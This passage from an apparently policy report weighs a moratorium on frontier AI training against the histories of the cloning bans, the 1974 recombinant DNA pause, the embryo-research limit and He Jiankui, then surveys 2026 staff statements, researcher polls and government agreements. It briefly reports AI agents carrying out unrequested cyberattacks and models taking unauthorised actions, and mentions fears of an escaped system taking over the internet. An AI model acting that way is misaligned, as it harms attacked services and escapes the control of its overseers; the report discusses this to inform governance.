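A ban can also stop an industry from forming. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission thought this might be one of a ban's strongest effects, because companies with money invested in cloning would press to use it before it was safe. No such companies formed around human cloning, so legislators never had to shut down an established business.

### A visible child and little advantage for a state

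A DNA test would prove that a child had been cloned, but without one the child would look like a close relative of the person copied, and a family that wanted a child rather than publicity could keep the cloning secret. The preparations would be harder to hide. The macaque work of 2019 used 13 surrogates for each live birth, and a similar human project would involve surrogates, egg donors and clinic staff, any of whom could report it.

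Countries have had little reason to care which of them clones a human first. A clone takes as long to grow up as any other child and has no abilities that the original lacked. A country that obeyed a ban would lose almost nothing if another cheated. This may be why countries have done without inspections since the United Nations failed to agree on a treaty.

### What the record can separate

Criminal law cannot fully explain the absence of human clones, because nobody is known to have tried even in several places where cloning is not a crime. Condemnation cannot fully explain it either, because several people said they would go ahead regardless. Until 2018, the failure of the technique is enough to explain it. Someone with money, a willing clinic and no law to fear would probably still have failed. Restraint has therefore been tested for less than nine years.

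The other causes are hard to separate even in those years, because they reinforce one another. The danger to the child is the main reason scientists and the American commission gave for stopping, and it presumably puts off parents too. A clear test would require a safe method, a country that allowed cloning and people willing to pay, and the three have never coincided. The record also doesn't show how much the lack of advantage for states contributed, because that has been the same everywhere.

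### The argument from cloning to AI

People often bring up cloning when they debate whether a long halt to AI would require a world government. In one online exchange, a supporter of a halt argued that it would not. The supporter expected a taboo to make heavy policing unnecessary if people everywhere accepted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, would probably cause human extinction. As evidence, the supporter said that no human clones exist, even though there is no global police force to prevent them.

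The AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied that such a taboo was possible but unlikely. Several well-funded companies are already trying to build advanced AI, which he doubted had ever been true of human cloning. The expected payoff from AI is also larger and comes sooner. Developers can copy a finished model, whereas each clone requires another pregnancy. Barnett added that few people feel disgust at a chatbot, and that AI chips also have ordinary uses such as video games.

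The strongest objection to the comparison is that the cloning bans required almost nobody to give up a working business, while a moratorium on frontier training would require some of the world's richest companies to stop their main activity. Clonaid never showed that it could clone anything, and even the disputed report about R3 Bio concerns a small startup's ideas rather than an industry.

The supporter answered that opinions can change, since eugenics was respectable until the Nazis adopted it, and that disgust at AI might grow once it controls robots that take people's jobs. The supporter added that governments would at first need to restrict only large concentrations of chips, not home computers. This last point is sound for today's largest training runs, but the eugenics example is less reassuring because that taboo followed a catastrophe.

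Fear of extinction could in principle support a stronger taboo than cloning ever had. Cloning a child mainly endangers the child and the surrogates, but a developer who caused human extinction would die too. Anyone who believed AI posed that risk would have a selfish reason to stop, even if rivals continued. But the taboo would not restrain developers who thought the risk was small, and they would still see a large reward. Cloners had dead and deformed animals as evidence of danger. Barnett expects no comparable agreement about AI, because the arguments are speculative and a dangerous system might behave well at first. The supporter conceded that this was "a massive problem" and hoped that agreement would not have to wait for a disaster.

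Cloning shows that people can leave a feasible technology unused for years without a world government. But it is weak evidence that they would do the same with frontier AI, which lacks most of the conditions that made it easy to refrain from cloning.

| Reason the cloning bans may have held | Does it hold for frontier training? | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The technique is dangerous and usually fails | No | Training regularly produces useful models, and the feared harm would come later instead of appearing in failed attempts. |
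| Few people want the product | No | Companies pay for very expensive runs because they expect customers to buy the result. |
| Scientists condemn it | Partly | Prominent researchers have called for a halt, but many others work for the companies that train the models. |
| The law punishes it | Not yet | No binding moratorium is in force, and a new one would have to restrain an industry that already exists. |
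| A violation is visible and gives a state little advantage | Mostly no | Large data centres are hard to hide, but a prohibited run inside one is less obvious and could give a state an economic or military lead. |

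## Building professional consensus

Professional consensus means broad agreement among practitioners that something should not be done, backed by sanctions they control. Scientists broadly agreed in opposing human cloning but had few sanctions, and the difficulty of the technique did much to prevent it. Biologists have also tried to restrain research that was easier to do and more useful to them, with mixed success. Their experience shows what AI researchers would need before a norm against frontier training could support a moratorium.

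### How a profession enforces a norm

A university biologist depends on colleagues throughout a career. Other scientists review applications for the grants that pay for the laboratory, and a funding agency can withdraw funding from anyone who breaks its conditions. Journal editors can reject a paper about an experiment that lacked ethical approval, which denies the researcher credit for the work. Medical boards can revoke a doctor's licence. Universities can dismiss staff, and other scientists can refuse to work with an offender.

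These sanctions need no new law, but they affect only people who want something the profession controls. Most also come after the act, so they deter only researchers who expect colleagues to find out.

### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned that the altered bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment.

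In July 1974 Berg and ten other prominent researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, to consider issuing guidelines. Nobody is known to have broken the pause.

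The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced most of it with rules that matched precautions to an experiment's estimated danger. The safest work needed only good laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976 and began relaxing them in 1979, after years without a known accident.

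The guidelines had force because researchers who broke them could lose their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval. He lost several grants and a senior post.

The pause was easier to keep than a halt to frontier training would be. It covered a few well-defined experiments in a small number of laboratories, most of which relied on public money, and no company yet depended on the technique. The researchers who proposed the pause were among those who would have done the experiments. They could expect a decision within months, so they lost little by waiting.

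### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1979, an ethics board advising the US government proposed that scientists not grow human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation. A British committee recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Around day 14, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. People disagree about the moral importance of this change, but a limit in days is easy to state and to check against laboratory records.

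For decades the 14-day limit on human embryo research was easy to obey, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and ended their experiments to respect the limit. From then on, the limit stopped scientists from doing work they could do and wanted to do.

Five years later, in its 2021 guidelines, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from the list of prohibited work and allowed reviewers to consider them case by case where national law permits, with no new maximum. The British limit remained in force because only Parliament can change it, although the fertility regulator has since proposed extending it to 28 days. Professional guidelines can therefore change faster than a statute, which helps when evidence improves but makes them a weak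 basis for a long moratorium.

### He Jiankui and the norm against editing babies

On 25 November 2018 news broke that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had created the first gene-edited babies. He had altered the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass these changes on to their own children. Organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to proceed with heritable gene editing without evidence of safety and broad public agreement.

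He Jiankui got around most of the profession's controls. He raised money privately, and Chinese investigators found that members of his team had forged an ethics approval. Several American scientists knew of the plan and some advised against it, but none raised a public alarm, so the norm failed while colleagues could still have prevented the births.

Soon after the work became public, more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned it and He's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two collaborators. The punishment may have deterred others, but it could not undo the births. An AI moratorium that relied on punishing violations afterwards would have the same weakness, with more at stake if the model were dangerous.

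The norm against heritable genome editing now faces a commercial test. In May 2025, two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy, along with an industry group called the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium on the practice. The Alliance's members treat patients with non-heritable gene therapies, so a moratorium would cost them little and might protect their reputation.

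In the same year, investors funded startups that wanted to edit embryos. One, Preventive, raised about $30 million and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless research showed the method was safe. Such companies need no public grants, and they could sell to parents without publishing in a journal. The main obstacle in the United States is a law, renewed with the budget, that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of embryo editing.

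### The July 2026 staff statement

AI researchers have not agreed on anything like the 1974 pause. The closest they have come is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of leading AI companies. They warn that these companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to create the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

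The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They want the option of slowing down later, with a third party to check that everyone does. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". This modest request probably helped to attract signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi, a supporter, counts the choice of "pacing" over "pause" and the focus on preparation among the statement's key moves.

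The statement *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the head of Anthropic and several of its other founders. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. A later version lists 1,386 people, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival. Sutskever added that pacing can work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

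Support was uneven across the industry. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a launch-day copy of the signatory list, shows 533 signatories at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic therefore supplied nearly half, although Google and Meta are far larger. Only 18 signatories worked elsewhere, at least ten of them at Thinking Machines, Inherent, Microsoft or Amazon, so xAI and all Chinese developers together supplied at most eight.

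The list is also a poor measure of opinion among researchers. It includes recruiters and sales staff, and 267 people signed anonymously. Signers did not have to give anything up, unlike Berg and the other biologists, who asked for a halt to their own work.

Employers supported the statement but also pursued other aims that would make pacing harder. Four days earlier, the head of Nvidia had published a case for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined a letter supporting such models. Once a capable model's weights are public, its developers can no longer control who trains it further.

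### What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys reach people outside the leading companies, but few have asked directly about a moratorium. Most recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests concern extends well beyond campaigners. But the figure combines researchers who want a slower pace with those who want a halt, so it does not show majority support for a moratorium.

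An earlier survey found less support for slowing down. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 to take a survey in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Their published response rate of 7.6% includes every survey started. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten respondents thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should. Rejecting the fastest possible pace is a much weaker position than supporting a pause, so we cannot use the two surveys to measure how far opinion moved between 2024 and 2026.

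Among the same researchers, 87% of those who responded thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing worried them most, 3% named existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or future) and 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use, misuse, misinformation or jobs.

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing risks deserved higher priority.

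The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already causing harm. That probability may justify a moratorium, but the low ranking of extinction among researchers' concerns suggests that few of them would campaign for one.

Critics think the 2023 survey's questions encouraged alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because many of the questions assumed what he called a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey's organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they paid respondents, kept extinction out of the invitation and obtained a 15% response rate. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This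 is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result, but it does not remove the effect of asking people to put a number on something they had barely considered.

### Why many researchers disagree

Some researchers think the existential risk from AI is negligible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the example of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who puts it at effectively zero. This is a minority view among the experts surveyed for the paper, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts who knew least about AI safety also worried least. This may be because learning about the field makes people more concerned, or because people who are already concerned are more likely to study it.

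The danger has become harder to dismiss as AI does more of the work of building AI. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. Most of those with little concern were academics. Researchers who see the newest systems at work may have better evidence, but many work for companies that benefit when people believe their products are powerful.

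Other researchers have different priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose their three main concerns for 2025–2030. No more than 27% chose any one risk. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, followed by the centralisation of power. A halt to training would do little about the misuse of existing models.

Many people who fear AI also worry about rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes fears in American companies and government that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. A researcher who shares these fears may support an international agreement but refuse to stop work without one.

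### Which sanctions could work in AI

Even if AI researchers agreed completely, they would lack the controls that biologists have through research grants and journals, because the companies that train frontier models need neither.

| Sanction | In biology | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Public agencies can withdraw grants. | Investors and customers pay for training because they want better models. |
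| Publication | Journals can reject unethical experiments. | Companies can sell a model without publishing how they made it. |
| Licences | Doctors need one, as do fertility clinics in some countries. | Nobody needs a professional licence to train a model. |
| Employment | Universities and hospitals can dismiss offenders. | The employer orders the training, so staff who refuse are more likely to lose their jobs. |
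| Reputation | Colleagues can refuse to work with an offender. | Colleagues could do the same, but building the best model still brings prestige. |

Professional societies and conferences have little power over frontier AI companies. The Association for Computing Machinery can expel members who break its code of ethics, but people can work at a frontier company without joining. AI conferences can reject papers on ethical grounds, but rejection matters much less to a company that keeps its methods secret than to academics.

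Staff do control their own labour. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a training researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic and urged people at other companies to call for different conditions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that two senior colleagues publicly supported some of Coxon's claims while remaining at the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Staff at Anthropic can therefore hold this belief and continue to build frontier models. Many staff there think a less careful company would take the lead if theirs stopped.

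The resignation drew attention, including a TIME cover story (Perrigo, *The AI Tipping Point*, 2026), but there is little sign that staff pressure has stopped major training. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. On 28 August, a month after the staff statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes researchers and executives who do not think they can safely slow the race themselves, so they want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint.

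A collective refusal would have more force than separate resignations, since a company can replace one person more easily than a whole team. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge. Each signatory would promise to quit frontier work, but only once a set number of employees at every frontier company, in every country, had made the same promise, so early signatories would not give up their jobs for nothing.

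The condition that makes the pledge fair is also hard to meet. Staff at a single company could block the pledge by not signing, and employees in China might face greater risks if they organised. Signatories could also break their promise when the time came, particularly if they owned shares that would lose value. The 2026 statement attracted few or no signatures from several of the companies the pledge would need.

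This leverage may also shrink. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to need fewer researchers as AI improved itself, adding, "You become irrelevant." If that happens, a strike would delay a training run less, so staff who want to withhold their labour as a sanction have reason to organise early.

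Someone inside a company may notice a prohibited run that inspectors miss, as He Jiankui's confidants knew about the edited embryos before the public did. A moratorium could require staff to report violations and protect those who do. Without a moratorium, an employee who learns of a very large training run usually has no violation to report.

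## Getting governments and companies to join

Companies can slow down voluntarily, but they can reverse that decision as soon as a competitor pulls ahead. A binding moratorium therefore requires laws in enough countries that developers cannot move elsewhere to avoid it. Company leaders and governments discussed limits far more openly in 2026 than before, but no government agreed to restrict training.

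### Which countries have to take part

Any agreement has to begin with the United States and China. The strongest models come from American companies, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified was in the United States, and about 15% was in China.

Taiwan and the Netherlands matter because TSMC and ASML are based there, and South Korea matters because its companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. These governments could cut off new supplies to a country that refused to join, but they could not take back chips already installed. Countries that host data centres for foreign customers, such as the United Arab Emirates, would also have to join, or a developer could rent computing power there for a run that its own government had forbidden.

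Some proposals start with only democracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that an escaped AI system, or a biological weapon designed with AI, would also threaten people outside the coalition. Democracies could still agree on rules and use their control of chip supplies as leverage, but they could not bind Chinese developers.

A government's signature may also be less durable than it looks. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty. A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate's approval, but a later president can usually abandon it.

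### The September proposals from company leaders

Amodei published his essay arguing for pacing on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for acting now. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement). A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

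He thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he believed even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted government support for the agreement between developers, which is legally difficult because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

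For the third step, he described several international agreements in order of difficulty, which the Associated Press summarised in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, and a full pause would be the hardest.

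Amodei argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing AI self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared this speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. The treaties suggest that bitter rivals can limit something they consider vital. But inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can measure the speed of self-improvement.

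Two competitors quickly supported Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. He also said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman told employees the company was considering slowing its development. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, so he has a commercial interest in a rival company.

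None of this amounted to support for a moratorium, and neither Amodei nor Altman named a maximum rate of improvement.

### The White House Accord and proposals for US law

President Donald Trump resisted a slowdown, largely because his administration did not want to lose the US lead over China. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework under which companies could voluntarily submit frontier models for federal review. The framework was still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Outsiders could not judge how strict the review was or whether it could delay a model.

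Pressure increased after the attacks by AI agents, and on 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". The signatories promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking others in unintended ways.

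The government has since set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to check whether companies keep their word, but an auditor can enforce a limit on training only if someone sets one. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility. The Accord mentions possible future laws without saying what they would require.

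*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on 30 November 2026, outlines a possible federal law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and a waiting period before a company could use a new model to improve the next one. It would also let the government block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, without a general moratorium. The outline is a proposal by a company's chief executive and has no legal force.

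A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 would halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards. It has not become law. If it did, it would slow the growth of computing power in the United States, but companies could keep training on the chips they already had or build abroad.

### China's position and the talks with Washington

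China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's September essay within two days. The ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", in remarks carried by the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated one executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy.

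The Chinese complaint arose because Amodei had asked for cooperation with China while also asking Washington not to sell it powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by the Global Times, thought these requests contradicted each other, because the restrictions were meant to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

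A moratorium could make this conflict worse. If both countries froze their training at current levels, China would remain behind, so Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to chips for permitted uses. But Amodei still favours strict export controls in his November essay. Those controls may be useful in a negotiation only if the United States is prepared to relax them.

The rejection leaves open whether China would accept other limits. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes an industry analyst who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, but also reports that Beijing had released its own updated framework on AI risks. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have studied an earlier Anthropic proposal for leading developers to slow or pause training together, and have highlighted its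 strict conditions. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI cooperation organisation, partly to widen access to the technology. Chinese officials thus favour a form of international cooperation that does not include a halt to training.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help prevent either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would also be useful under a moratorium, when one side might need to explain a suspicious training run quickly.

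Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, and the public accounts differ. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government mentioned a limit on training. Without a shared text, either government could later deny having agreed to what the other claimed.

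### The UN, the Paris Call and where each initiative stands

In a speech on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Singapore has also proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. In a framework convention, countries first agree on general aims and institutions, then negotiate specific limits later. This makes joining easier, but training could continue for years before the limits were in place. The UN negotiation on cloning took more than three years and produced only a nonbinding declaration.

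Two weeks before Guterres spoke, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among the absentees. Their absence matters more than the number of signatures because these four control so much of frontier development.

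| Initiative | Legal force in December 2026 | Does it limit training? |
|---|---|---|
| September statements by company leaders | Voluntary | No |
| US framework for reviewing frontier models | Voluntary | No published limit |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with deadlines for auditors and standards | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No published binding commitments | No |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | No |
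| UN secretary-general's proposed framework | A request to governments | Not yet decided |
| Amodei's outline for a US law | None; binding if enacted | Yes, the government could block dangerous runs |
| Sanders's bill | None; binding if enacted | Indirectly, by stopping new data centres |

### What the companies did after September

Model releases show little sign of slowing. On the day the companies signed the Accord, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model, along with a cheaper version. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. Google, which had signed the Accord, released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis noted that this was Google's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with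 Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

Chinese developers, who had made no such pledges, also kept releasing models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November. An American company that had skipped its autumn releases would have given its Chinese and domestic competitors a chance to catch up.

The releases did not break the September pledges, which contained no schedule or capability limit. Developers had probably done much of the training before September, and Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast. But a pledge compatible with almost any release schedule does little to reassure a rival, because a company deciding whether to hold back needs to know what its competitors will give up and for how long.

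The companies accepted some delays. OpenAI held back an earlier Astra model to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks, and postponed its stock market listing while it worked on safety. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that those 14 days are much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. A company may reasonably accept a longer wait only if its competitors must wait too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 14-day wait before each new model could help with research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, while the legal version would delay it by about two months. These forecasts are uncertain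 and come from the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the shorter wait hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in fog near the Grand Canyon.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Shares can move for many reasons in a single morning, but investors do not seem to have expected the measures to cost the company much, though a real moratorium would cost it far more.

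### Could the companies write rules that favour themselves?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably sincere but argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. The company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. It already ran many of the tests and audits that Amodei wanted the government to require of competitors. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

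A rule can favour the company that proposes it and still reduce danger. Amodei's outline would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, so it would not reliably give the company a permanent advantage. Altman's support shows that at least one major competitor did not consider the general idea a threat. But Altman also runs one of the leading AI companies, so his support does not reassure smaller developers, which a limit could shut out.

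Karpf's stronger point is that supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. Companies that can choose their own auditors and standards have much more room to weaken the audits and the standards. This is particularly true of the Accord, which leaves most of the policing to its signatories. The point supports having governments write and enforce a moratorium themselves, using evidence from companies without giving them control of the rules.

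### Would rivals gain from a halt?

The main obstacle for many governments is fear of other governments. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that states increasingly connect AI with survival and military advantage. Washington would not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was complying, and Beijing would hesitate to stop while American firms were ahead.

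Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that the problem is so hard. Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all warned that AI could be extremely dangerous, and Grace asks why such influential people could not simply agree among themselves. Events since April have partly tested this idea. Senior executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia met at the White House in September and signed an agreement, but it did not slow training. Access to one another was evidently not enough, though they might have agreed on more if the president had wanted them to, and without legal protection they had reason to be careful about limiting competition.

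Verification would answer part of the fear, but it would not settle who should be ahead when training stops.

### Pacing now or negotiating a pause

Amodei opposes a general halt. His November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a halt could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive people of great benefits, and he believes developers can make AI safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

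A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it included a verifiable global freeze with China. The two positions are compatible if his main objection is to the United States stopping alone. But his arguments about the benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely would also count against a joint pause, so he may be less committed to one than the headline suggests.

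Lifland and the AI Futures Project propose the opposite order. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Much of this dispute depends on how long safety research will take. Amodei expects one or two extra years to help a great deal, and the United States might gain them by using up part of its lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead, so China would have to take part. Nobody can yet show which estimate is right. Under Lifland's plan, China could also prolong the talks and catch up while American developers are paused. The threat to resume would limit this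 only if Chinese officials believed it.

Lifland suggests one agreement that would postpone superintelligence for much longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a prohibition that might last for decades and concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead. It presents the agreement as a long-term goal that governments are unlikely to adopt soon.

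### Public opinion

In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55% of Americans said slowing AI would be good, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. An AP-NORC poll in October found that majorities in both main parties thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% of adults thought it was developing too slowly.

This gives politicians a reason to act, but the pollsters did not ask whether people would trust China to comply with a halt. Opponents also have money to spend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

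Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more nervousness about AI in Europe and North America, and more excitement in Asia and Latin America. Governments in the more enthusiastic regions may feel less pressure at home to join a moratorium and may ask for more in return, such as access to existing models or help building their own AI industries.

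## Choosing what to prohibit and where to set the limit

Governments that agreed on a moratorium would still have to define what it prohibits, in terms that a company's lawyers and an inspector would interpret the same way. They could prohibit certain training runs, research, or uses of finished models, or they could prohibit any model that reaches a stated capability. Each option leaves developers a different way to continue their work.

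### Pretraining alone or all training

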